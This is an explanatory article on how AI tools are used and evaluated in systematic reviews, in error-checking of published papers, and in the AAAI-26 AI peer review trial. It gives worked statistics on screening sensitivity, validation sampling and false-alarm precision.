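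A doctor who follows a clinical guideline has much less opportunity to check its evidence. The guideline may rest on a review that cites dozens of papers, one of which may cite a trial that does not exist. Nobody can expect her to trace every claim to its source between appointments. The guideline's authors can check the evidence behind each recommendation, and the review's publisher could have looked up the references before publication.

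## Systematic reviews done partly or wholly by AI

Many systematic reviews take more than a year to finish. AI tools now help with every step of the work. One system, otto-SR, reproduced and updated twelve reviews in two days, its developers reported in 2025.

### From question to pooled result

Reviewers begin by framing a question and writing a protocol, which fixes their methods in advance. Chatbots can propose questions and draft protocols. Cochrane, a non-profit network that publishes systematic reviews of healthcare, refers its authors to guidance that requires them to check all such output, because it may be incomplete, irrelevant or too close to an existing review. Mistakes at this stage are fairly easy to catch, since the reviewers have to read the protocol anyway.

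Reviewers traditionally search by combining terms with "and" and "or", running the query in several databases and publishing it so that others can repeat the search. An AI search tool takes a question in ordinary language instead and does not always show where it searched. Some of these tools have returned fewer than half of the studies found by a traditional search, according to *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, the software company Nested Knowledge's summary of the RAISE guidelines on AI in reviews. Reviewers can use such tools to explore a subject or look for extra studies, but they still need the traditional search.

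Two people then usually screen every title and abstract separately, followed by the full text of the remaining records. AI can help in two ways. A ranking tool learns from the reviewers' first decisions and moves the most promising records to the top of the list, so that the reviewers can stop before the end. It is hard to know when to stop, and RAISE, as quoted by Nested Knowledge, considers the available stopping rules "largely overconfident". Alternatively, a language model can apply the eligibility criteria to each record and give a decision. Elicit, which sells a screening tool, reports a sensitivity of 97% on abstracts and 99.5% on full texts.

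Once reviewers have chosen the studies, they extract data such as who took part, what they received and how many improved. Language models seem more likely to omit data at this step than to get them wrong. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini on randomised trials from several clinical fields. The extracted data were mostly right, but all three models missed key information. Task-specific prompts raised the share of the data they found by up to 15%.

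*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports the results of a two-year research programme. With experts overseeing the work, AI systems extracted 85–98% of the data, and 98–100% of what they extracted was accurate. They left out more when a study had many subgroups or a lot of data, or when its findings were not significant. The missing non-significant findings are the most worrying, because a meta-analysis without them will make a treatment look better than it is.

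Accuracy can also fall when a method is used on new material. In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy averaged only 84.4% on one outside set of studies. They then adjusted their method and reached 96.3%, about as good as an earlier extraction by hand. Because they made the adjustment after seeing the poor result, a review team using the method on another subject might not do as well. They conclude that the system can help a human reviewer extract text but cannot yet replace people for extracting numbers.

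Reviewers also judge each study's risk of bias, meaning how far its design could have distorted the result. In a drug trial, for example, they check whether staff could have predicted which treatment the next patient would get. Reviewers often disagree about these judgements, so it is hard to assemble a set of correct answers for testing AI tools. Nested Knowledge's summary of RAISE warns of a high risk that AI will invent details at this step.

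Ordinary statistical software does the pooling. A language model can write the code if a reviewer knows enough to check it, but RAISE does not accept using a language model to combine the results itself. Thomas and Hair explain in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that "Summarisation is not synthesis". A chatbot can summarise ten trials fluently without establishing whether they were similar enough to combine.

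Losses at successive steps compound. If a search finds 90% of the relevant studies, screening keeps 95% of those, and extraction captures 92% of their data, only about 79% of the relevant data reaches the meta-analysis. Reporting the figure for only one step can therefore make a review seem more complete than it is.

### The otto-SR study

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) introduced otto-SR, a system built by a team from the University of Toronto, Harvard, MIT and elsewhere. According to the developers' summary page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the user uploads the records that a search has found. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts each PDF into structured text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens the abstracts and then the full papers, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data. The developers say otto-SR supports a review "from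 initial search to analysis", but its screening figures cannot include studies that the search missed. All three models date from early 2025, so current ones might do better.

A revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes four tests. The tests of screening and data extraction compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. The table includes specificity, the share of irrelevant records that a screener correctly excludes.

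| Task | Material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | 32,357 records from five reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: specificity | the same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction: accuracy | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The researchers missed about 18% of the relevant studies, and otto-SR missed about 3%. Both wrongly kept about 2% of the irrelevant records.

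The third test compared otto-SR's risk-of-bias judgements with reference ratings for 345 studies. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2 (where 1 is perfect), was 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. AC2 can be high when most studies receive the same rating, so the score of 0.98 does not show how well otto-SR recognised the few seriously flawed trials, which reviewers most need to find.

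Finally, the team used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of a full issue of twelve Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra 50 may have appeared after the original searches, so the Cochrane reviewers did not necessarily overlook them. The median number of studies that otto-SR wrongly excluded per review was zero, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. If quartiles were calculated in the usual way, otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies from nine of the reviews and at least one from each of the other three.

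With the new data, the results of two of the twelve reviews became statistically significant and the result of a third stopped being significant. This doesn't necessarily mean that doctors should treat anyone differently, because a small change in the estimate can move a result across the threshold if it was already close. A guideline committee would want to see how large each effect was before and after the new data were added.

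Two human reviewers examined every discrepancy to verify otto-SR's screening and extraction before the team accepted the new results. The changed findings are therefore evidence for AI with human checking, and the two days may not include the time spent checking. In their first abstract, the developers claimed "superhuman performance" and a saving of about 12 work-years. In the revised abstract, they claim only high performance and leave out the work-years, though Cao repeated both original claims in an abstract for a health economics conference in May 2026.

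The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study, because the people did surprisingly badly. Working in pairs, they missed 18.3% of the relevant studies. Flemyng et al. (2025), writing for Cochrane and three other organisations, cite an estimate that a single reviewer screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. According to Elicit's page, two reviewers would miss only 2% (a sensitivity of 98%).

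The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Reviewers tend to keep doubtful papers at the abstract stage, where Elicit puts their specificity at only 69%. The otto-SR test, by contrast, counted the original reviews' decisions after full-text screening as correct. The original review teams had written the eligibility criteria and knew how they meant to apply them, while the researchers in the test may have had only the written version. The study is good evidence that otto-SR outperformed these researchers, but weaker evidence that it would outperform the team behind a Cochrane review.

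All the reviews in the test were already public, so the models might also have been trained on them and learned which trials they included. Thomas and Hair list such contamination among the concerns about testing language models. It could have raised otto-SR's score for finding the original studies, but it would not readily explain how the system found eligible studies that were missing from the reviews.

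Outsiders have had little chance to check Otto-SR. The librarian who compiled UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* could not assess the system in July 2025 because they had no access, and the page describes it as still unreleased in 2026. This is a common problem. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, including Cao, found in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that evaluations of such models rarely came with verifiable safeguards.

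### Cochrane's own test

Cochrane has begun a more realistic test, called CESAR. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) is its published protocol. Review teams will use AI tools during real reviews, and the researchers will compare the results with those of people working without AI. The protocol's preprint, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. The researchers will measure sensitivity, specificity, precision, the time spent, whether a tool gives the same answer twice, and the effect of its errors.

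Cochrane plans to include about 15 review updates in the study. Since the teams will be deciding on the new records for the first time, no model can have learned those decisions from a published review. The researchers can drop a tool that performs badly and add another without restarting the study, which matters because AI companies replace their models every few months.

Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. In a National Academies presentation, Nested Knowledge scored 8 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, otto-SR scored 7 and Laser AI scored 6. That score was only one consideration, and Cochrane did not choose otto-SR. It removed two other candidates because they had no publicly available evaluation studies. Cochrane expects results in the latter part of 2026.

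### When five lost studies matter

Suppose the search for a review of a migraine drug returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. An AI screener with 95% sensitivity keeps 95 of them and wrongly excludes five. With otto-SR's specificity of 97.9%, it would also keep about 208 irrelevant records. The reviewers can remove those by reading them, but the five missed studies are among nearly 9,700 excluded records.

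Whether this matters depends on how the lost studies would have affected the pooled result. A simple meta-analysis averages the trials' results, weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Larger trials usually have smaller standard errors, so they count for more.

If all 100 trials have equal weight, losing five does little harm. Say the 95 trials the screener kept show an average improvement of 5 points on a 100-point scale, and the five it lost show none. The average over all 100 is then 4.75 points, so the review overstates the benefit by 0.25 points. Losing five trials at random would not bias the average, and would widen the confidence interval by only about 2.6%.

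Now suppose that one of the lost trials is large enough to carry 30% of the total weight and found an improvement of only 1 point. If the rest average 5 points, the correct result is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1, or 3.8 points. The review would report 5, and a committee that required at least 4 points would recommend the drug by mistake. The screener's sensitivity would still be 95%, because that measure counts every trial equally, whether it has 20 people or 20,000.

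A few lost studies can also matter when only some of the trials measured an outcome. Suppose eight of the 100 reported how well patients slept, each with a standard error of 2 points, and two of the five lost studies are among them. The six remaining trials show an average improvement of 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.6, which is statistically significant. In the two lost trials, sleep worsened by 1 point on average. With all eight, the average improvement is 1.25 points and the interval is about –0.1 to 2.6, so the result is no longer significant.

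Many reviews include few studies. The twelve Cochrane reviews in the otto-SR study originally had about five each. If each relevant study has a 96.7% chance of passing screening, as with otto-SR, a review of five studies has a 15% chance of missing at least one. At the human researchers' 81.7%, the chance is 64%. Missing one trial in five can easily alter a result, just as removing retracted trials changed small meta-analyses the most. If otto-SR's advantage over people holds up, it would be very valuable for reviews of this size.

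These calculations treat every study as equally easy to find. In practice, a screener is more likely to miss a study with an unusual design or a vague abstract, and another tool may miss the same one. Covidence, which sells review software, argues that even a system that is usually correct may be unsuitable if it makes mistakes where judgement matters most.

### What a review team has to justify

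Members of several review organisations wrote RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) to set common expectations for AI tools used in evidence synthesis, which covers systematic reviews and similar studies. They released a first version in September 2024 and later expanded it to three papers, with more than 30 authors joining the original team. Guidance that Cochrane announced in March 2026 sorts uses of AI by how much checking they need.

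| Step | Position under RAISE |
|---|---|
| Framing the question and drafting the protocol | People must check all the output |
| Exploring the literature with an AI search agent | Acceptable, but not as the formal search |
| Screening records | The team must validate the tool within the review |
| Extracting data | The team must validate the tool within the review |
| Judging risk of bias | The same, and only as a supplement to human judgement |
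| Combining results with a language model | Not acceptable |

Thomas and Hair distinguish validation from verification. People verify an AI tool's output by checking that it is correct. They validate the tool by testing how well it performs on their particular review and, if it does well enough, accepting outputs that nobody has checked. Validation can save far more work, but it depends on how good the test is and what performance counts as good enough. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold.

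Flemyng and colleagues applied these recommendations in a joint position statement, which four journals published simultaneously in 2025. It covers authors who work with Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, whose reviews extend well beyond medicine. These authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review.

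Reviewers have to justify their choice of AI tool in the protocol, before they know the results. The evidence can come from published evaluations, and it is stronger if those covered similar subjects and kinds of study. A tool tested only on English-language drug trials, for example, may do badly in a review of school programmes that includes papers in Spanish. If there is little evidence, reviewers may need to pilot the tool on their own records. Under the statement, they should also consider who will use the review and how much harm an error could do, so a quick map of a research field may need less proof than a review that will determine whether patients get a drug.

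Review authors must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including decisions on eligibility, extracted data, ratings of bias and draft conclusions. They must give the tool's name, version and date of use, explain what it did and how they validated it, and declare any interest they have in it. The version matters because a company may replace the model behind a product without renaming the product. Where practical, they must also publish the prompts and outputs. They generally need not list a tool that only corrected spelling.

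A review's authors remain responsible for it, including for the decision to use AI. The four organisations also ask, but do not require, developers to publish their evaluations and their tools' limitations. If a developer withholds this information, authors have less evidence to justify using its tool.

The statement also mentions a less risky use of AI, as a second reviewer in rapid reviews, where one person often screens the abstracts alone, with the 13% risk of missing a relevant study. A study would then be lost only if both excluded it, so adding the tool could not lose a study that the person would have kept. If the tool missed 5% of relevant studies, independently of the person, the combined risk would fall to 0.65%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a badly written abstract can lead both to exclude the same study.

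### Checking a sample of the excluded records

Review teams often test a screening tool on a sample, since reading every record would cancel most of the time saved. In the migraine review, two people might screen a random 1,000 of the 10,000 records and compare their decisions with the tool's. About ten of the 1,000 will be relevant. If the tool finds all ten, its measured sensitivity is 100%, but a tool with a true sensitivity of 74% would also find all ten about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

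To show with 95% confidence that the tool's sensitivity is at least 95%, the team would need a sample containing 59 relevant studies, and the tool would have to find all of them (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05). If one record in a hundred is relevant, people would have to screen about 5,900 of the 10,000 records before relying on the tool for the rest. Validating a tool within a review is therefore hardest in large searches with few relevant studies, where reviewers most want the help.

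An alternative is to check a sample of the records the tool excluded. Suppose it excluded 9,000 records, and a reviewer reads 300 of them at random and finds no relevant study. If 1% of the excluded records were relevant, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the excluded records are relevant. But 1% of 9,000 is 90, so the tool could still have missed about 90 relevant studies. If it kept 95, its sensitivity could be as low as 95 out of 185, or 51%.

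Given the result of the check, the excluded records could plausibly contain up to 90 relevant studies, though the true number may well be zero. The check is poor at detecting a small number of missed studies. If the excluded records contain five relevant studies, a sample of 300 has only a 16% chance of including any of them. The table shows how slowly this chance rises with larger samples.

| Excluded records checked, out of 9,000, with no relevant study found | Missed studies that could remain, at 95% confidence | Chance of catching at least one, if there are five |
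|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 90 | 16% |
| 900 | about 28 | 41% |
| 2,250 | about 10 | 76% |
| 4,500 | about 4 | 97% |

As a rule of thumb, when a check of excluded records finds no missed studies, the error rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of records checked. Multiplying that rate by the total number of excluded records gives the number of studies that could have been missed. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, that number is about nine for 900 excluded records and about 900 for 90,000.

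This assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. If the checker also misses 13% of relevant studies, the 300 records count as only about 261, and the limit rises from 90 missed studies to about 103. Automation bias could make the checker miss more, so the checker should see the sample mixed with records that the tool kept, without knowing what the tool decided.

Samples of this size work much better for common errors. If 7% of the data points that a tool extracted are wrong, a check of 300 will find about 21 mistakes and place the error rate between roughly 4% and 10%. The team can then decide whether to check the rest. For excluded records, the team may do better to look where mistakes are most likely, for example by reading the records that the tool nearly kept, screening the excluded records again with a different tool, or searching them for trials cited in earlier reviews. These checks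 find more of the wrongly excluded studies for the same effort, but they cannot put an upper limit on how many remain because the records checked are not a random sample.

If a team reads 300 of its 9,000 excluded records and finds no relevant studies, it should report that up to about 90 could still be missing, not just that its check found no errors.

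## AI checks for errors in published papers

A systematic review can include every relevant study and still reach the wrong answer because one of the studies contains a mistake. Checking for retractions won't help until somebody has noticed the mistake and the journal has acted. Several groups now look for mistakes by having a language model read published papers and list apparent errors.

Software simpler than a language model already checks papers for some errors. Statcheck, for example, detects errors in how psychology papers report their statistics, as Penn Libraries' *the role of ai* explains. A language model can look for a much wider range of errors, such as a table that contradicts the text or an invalid step in a proof.

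### How a checker reads a paper

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that works in stages. Software first converts a paper's PDF into text. GPT-5 then lists objective mistakes, giving the page, equation or table where each one occurs. A second GPT-5 step rechecks the list, removes apparent false alarms, and marks as "substantive" any mistake that could change a result or mislead a typical reader. A smaller model sorts the mistakes by type, and GPT-5 suggests a correction where it can do so safely. The instructions exclude matters of opinion, such as whether the work is new or well designed. Checking a paper costs less than $0.50.

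The same model performs both steps, so it may misread the same passage twice. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skepthical, a checker that gets some of its evidence from outside the language model. Skepthical tests equations with computer algebra, checks numbers by running Python code, and retrieves the papers behind key citations.

If the authors have shared their data and code, a checker can also rerun the analysis. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) applied a reproduction workflow to a sample of 384 political science studies. The workflow fetches the files, recreates the software setup, runs the code and compares the output with the numbers in the published tables.

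Each checker flags possible errors, and some flags may be wrong. The people who run the checker decide whether to have an expert review a flag first, tell the authors privately, or post it directly on a website.

### The Black Spatula Project and YesNoError

In late 2024, news outlets warned that black plastic kitchen utensils contained worrying levels of flame retardants linked to cancer. A mathematical error in the underlying study had put a key chemical above the safe limit, when the true figure was a tenth of that limit. Researchers soon showed that an AI model could have spotted the error in seconds. According to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025), the incident led to two projects that use AI to look for mistakes in other papers.

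Steve Newman started The Black Spatula Project as an open group of volunteers. By early 2025 its tool had analysed about 500 papers. The group wants to learn how many errors language models can detect, how serious those errors are, and which models and prompts work best. Another project, YesNoError, has a proprietary tool that runs several AI agents on a paper at once, each trained to find a particular type of error, and combines their results. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* reports that both projects used OpenAI's o1, and that Black Spatula also tried Claude 3.5, at a cost of 15 cents to several dollars per paper.

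The projects also handled suspected errors differently. In early 2025, the Black Spatula volunteers contacted authors privately and did not publish the errors, while YesNoError listed flagged papers on its website, many of them before a person had checked the suspected errors. Authors could therefore learn that YesNoError had flagged their paper at the same time as everyone else.

heise online gives Black Spatula's rate of false alarms as around 10% and says that people, preferably experts in the field, must check what either tool finds. That checking is harder to expand than the software. Newman told FQxI's *The AI Paper Proofers* that the project had quickly become far more complicated than he imagined, and that some of the questions it raised were "almost philosophical in nature".

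### Mistakes in published AI papers

Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them and an average of 4.66 per paper.

| Venue | Papers | Mistakes flagged per paper | Change over time | Papers with a mistake marked substantive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 4.1 (2018) to 5.2 (2025) | 23.8% |
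| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 3.8 (2021) to 5.9 (2025) | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 5.0 (2022–23) to 5.5 (2025) | 36.0% |

Of the errors, 54.0% were in mathematics and formulas, 31.4% in the text, 9.3% in tables and figures, and 5.3% in cross-references, such as a pointer to the wrong equation. Most of the errors were minor. One paper, for example, gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. But another contained an invalid step in probability theory that undermined three of its four main theoretical results.

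The researchers examined all 316 of the checker's flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They were judging their own tool, and they drew the 60 papers only from those with at least one flag marked substantive, so the figure may not hold for the other papers. Some false alarms came from unusual notation, and others from the conversion to text, which in one paper dropped a square root sign and made a correct formula look wrong.

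The checker was less reliable at judging which mistakes mattered. It marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the researchers agreed on 62 (82%). That figure excludes the 53 false alarms. If the checker had marked all of those as substantive too, only 48% of its substantive flags would have been right. The abstract also overstates how well the checker corrected mistakes. According to the abstract, the checker can correctly fix 75.8% of the mistakes it identifies, but that is the share of its 207 suggested corrections that were right. It correctly fixed 65% of all 240 mistakes in that test.

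The researchers also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, so the researchers consider their counts conservative. Adjusting the average of 4.66 flags per paper for false flags gives about 3.9 real mistakes found, and adjusting that for missed mistakes gives about 6.5 present, though planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

The upward trend is based on flags rather than confirmed mistakes. The same checker read all the papers, so improvements in the model don't explain the rise. Longer appendices alone don't explain it either, because flags also increased when the researchers checked only the first ten pages of NeurIPS papers. False alarms may have become more common as papers changed, but to explain the whole rise at NeurIPS, their share would have had to grow from about 17% of flags in 2021 to about 46% in 2025. At least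 some of the increase is probably real.

### Tests with planted errors

Nobody knows all the mistakes in a real paper, so researchers usually measure sensitivity by planting errors and counting how many a checker finds. The organisers of the AAAI-26 conference trial did this with their SPECS benchmark. Another benchmark, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), contains 713 versions of papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, each with one planted error.

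Researchers had a language model, either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, list a paper's main claims and then rewrite passages so that one claim no longer held. The same model then searched the altered paper for errors, and the researchers discarded any inserted error it found. About 5% of the errors GPT-5 inserted and 32% of those Gemini inserted passed all the filters.

Five models then read the altered papers and could each return up to ten suspect passages, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best, flagging the planted error in 39.1% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 19.8%. Each model's top-ranked passage contained the error only 5–10% of the time. GPT-5 returned an average of about 8.5 passages per paper, so a person would have to read roughly 22 passages for each planted error found. Some of the other passages may have contained mistakes that were already in the paper.

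The researchers had removed the easier errors, so the 39.1% is not an estimate of what share of errors GPT-5 would find in ordinary papers. The filter also put GPT-5 at a particular disadvantage, because the remaining errors it had planted were ones it had already failed to find. It later found 30.9% of those, compared with 44.0% of the errors planted by Gemini.

Newer models have done better on other tests. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, the worst system found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a reader needed. From one paper, he removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without it, readers can't rule out that the authors measured many things and published only the ones that worked.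 To catch this kind of error, a checker has to notice that a sentence is missing rather than compare two numbers on the page.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues tested for false positives using 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and report rates below 10% for most systems on the unaltered papers. Flags on mathematics were the main source of false positives. Skepthical found 70.6% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning, compared with 61.3% and 81.1% for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. Skepthical's own developers ran this comparison and used its mathematics module to decide which mathematics flags were false, so an independent test would be more convincing.

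Checkers also find mistakes that nobody planted. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. An expert confirmed one AI criticism, that the authors had reported numbers in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible heart rate.

### Checking the code and data

Reading a paper can't reveal a mistake that exists only in the code, such as a wrongly merged dataset. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT helps people find such mistakes. The study randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for coding errors, and propose further tests of its findings.

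Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they wished. AI-led teams had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance, and could not read the paper, code or data themselves. An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims.

| Result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
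| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors. The difference in errors was only just statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.049), but was clearer after the researchers adjusted for the event, the software and the teams' skills (p = 0.006). Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may have tried harder without AI, or that those with AI may have left some of the responsibility to it, which would be a form of automation bias.

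People were not very good at finding errors either. Across all three groups, the average team missed about 85% of the known errors in its paper. The AI-led teams missed the most but did not report significantly more false errors than the others.

The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the rules prevented people in the AI-led teams from correcting obvious misunderstandings, so the 37% success rate is a poor guide to what a current AI agent could do. Brodeur and colleagues still think that AI with such a success rate could be useful as a first pass where nobody can afford a full human check, since reproducing one study costs top economics journals about $365 on average. In *The Replication Engine*, two of these researchers, Brodeur and Barbarioli, propose a pilot of automated audits that could later extend to fields from physics to climate science.

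### How many alarms are right

Before using an AI checker to audit a whole field, it helps to estimate how many of its flags would be correct. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers have a serious error. A checker that finds 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950 would flag about 78 papers, 30 correctly and about 48 wrongly. Its precision would be about 39%, and it would miss 20 papers with a serious error.

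A checker with a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly flags 5% of sound papers, which doesn't mean that 95% of its alarms are correct. There are 19 sound papers for every flawed one, so false alarms outnumber correct ones unless the checker catches at least 95% of the flawed papers.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, p, which is the share of papers that have a serious error. The precision is 0.6p ÷ (0.6p + 0.05(1 − p)).

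| Papers with a serious error, out of 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 11% |
| 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 39% |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 300 | 180 | 35 | 84% |

Half of a checker's alarms are correct when about 7.7% of papers have a serious error, but only about one in nine is correct when the same checker is used in a field where 1% do. This is one reason not to apply the 83.2% precision reported in *To Err Is Human* to serious errors in other fields. That figure counts every kind of mistake, and small mistakes seem to be in nearly every AI paper.

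Reducing false alarms improves precision more than finding extra errors does. If 50 of 1,000 papers were flawed, a checker that found all 50 but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would be correct in 51% of its flags. One that found only 60% of the flawed papers but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would be correct in 76% of its flags.

The definition of a false-alarm rate matters too. If Black Spatula's 10% means one alarm in ten is wrong, its alarms are fairly trustworthy. If it means the tool flags one sound paper in ten, a checker with the same rate that found 60% of the flawed papers in the example would raise 30 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 24% of its alarms would be right.

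If a website published all 78 alarms with the authors' names, it would falsely accuse about 48 groups of authors, or about 240 people at five authors per paper. If 5% of the roughly 3.5 million articles published in 2024 had serious errors, running the same checker on all 3.5 million would wrongly flag about 167,000. Readers could not tell a false alarm from a correct one without checking the paper.

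An alarm still raises the chance that a paper contains a serious error from 5% to 39%. An expert with time to read 78 papers would find far more errors by reading flagged papers than by reading a random 78, of which about four would contain serious errors. The alarms are therefore useful for deciding which papers to check, but they are not reliable enough to publish as findings.

### Whom to tell first

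The advantage of telling the authors privately is that they know the paper best and can often see at once that the checker misread their notation. A false alarm then takes up an hour or so of their time but doesn't damage their reputation. But they can ignore the message while readers go on relying on the paper, and authors rarely initiated the retractions that Xu, Fan and colleagues studied. Whoever sends the notice could therefore set a deadline and take a confirmed error to the journal if the authors don't reply.

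A check before publication avoids most of this trouble, because the authors can correct the paper before anyone relies on it. According to Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers*, both 2025 projects are meant to help researchers and journals find mistakes at this stage. Litvak reports that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have arranged to add assessments from Refine.ink, a commercial checker, to their journals' submission process. Manuscripts probably contain more errors than published papers, so a larger share of the alarms would be correct. But an editor who rejects a paper because of an unverified alarm does the authors harm that nobody outside the journal can see. The authors should be shown the alarm and given a chance to answer it. Checking manuscripts also doesn't find errors in papers that have already been published.

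Posting suspected errors publicly lets readers know about them sooner. Someone who saw the outside criticism of the apple cider vinegar trial, for example, could have treated its result with caution long before the retraction. Posting also lets other people check the claim. Checking takes only a calculator for an error like the one about black plastic. It is much harder for a disputed proof or a complicated statistical model, and people may remember the accusation even after someone has refuted it. Academica notes that some researchers worry about false positives and damage to reputations for this reason.

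New papers are best checked before publication. For papers already in print, private notice should usually come first, and the error should be made public only after an expert has confirmed it. Some public accusations could still be wrong. If the expert kept all 30 correct alarms in the example and dismissed 90% of the false ones, about five false alarms would remain, or one in seven of those posted. A public notice should therefore include the exact location of the alleged error, the reasoning behind the allegation and the authors' reply, so that readers can judge for themselves.

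## The AAAI-26 trial: one AI review for every paper

Besides finding errors, a referee has to judge whether a paper's question matters, whether the experiments answer it and what the paper adds to earlier work. In the second half of 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the largest AI conferences, had an AI system do all of this except give a verdict. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review for the main track of its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, received one AI review, meaning a peer review report written by an AI system and labelled as such. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who built the system, describe the trial and its results in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*.

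Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which send papers to referees as journals do but have to decide on all of them at once. AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and its committee nearly tripled to over 28,000 people. Other conferences have grown quickly too. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR rose from 3,422 in 2022 to 11,672 in 2025, and those to CHI, a conference on how people use computers, from 3,182 in 2023 to 6,730 in 2026. They think AI writing tools contribute to the growth.

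Human reviewing was inconsistent well before this, so an AI review doesn't have to be very good to be better than some human ones. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. At a 2023 conference on computational linguistics, authors complained that 12.9% of the reviews were poor, mostly because the criticisms were vague.

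### Where the AI review fitted in

AAAI reviews papers in two phases. In Phase 1, at least two people and the AI system reviewed each paper. A senior committee member read all the reviews and recommended whether to reject the paper or send it on to Phase 2. An area chair, who ranked above the senior member, then made a recommendation too. Papers in Phase 2 got more human reviewers, and their authors could reply to every review, including the AI review. The reviewers then discussed the paper, and the senior members recommended a decision. The senior members also received an AI summary of where the reviews agreed and differed.

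The AI review contained no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. AAAI hid it from a paper's reviewers until the author response period, or until the paper was rejected in Phase 1, so it could not influence the reports they were writing. AAAI also barred them from generating the content of those reports with AI. Senior members were not protected from automation bias in this way, because they could see the AI review as soon as it was ready, possibly before any human review had arrived.

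### From PDF to review

In early tests, the language model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. The system therefore first converted each PDF into structured text, with the mathematics and tables marked up, and gave the model both versions. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5, then worked through five stages. At each stage it received a separate prompt and everything it had written in the earlier stages.

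| Stage | What the model examined | Extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim | None |
| Presentation | Clarity and organisation | None |
| Evaluations | Datasets, comparisons with other methods, statistics | Python code |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Python code |
| Significance | Closely related published work, and what the paper adds to it | Web search |

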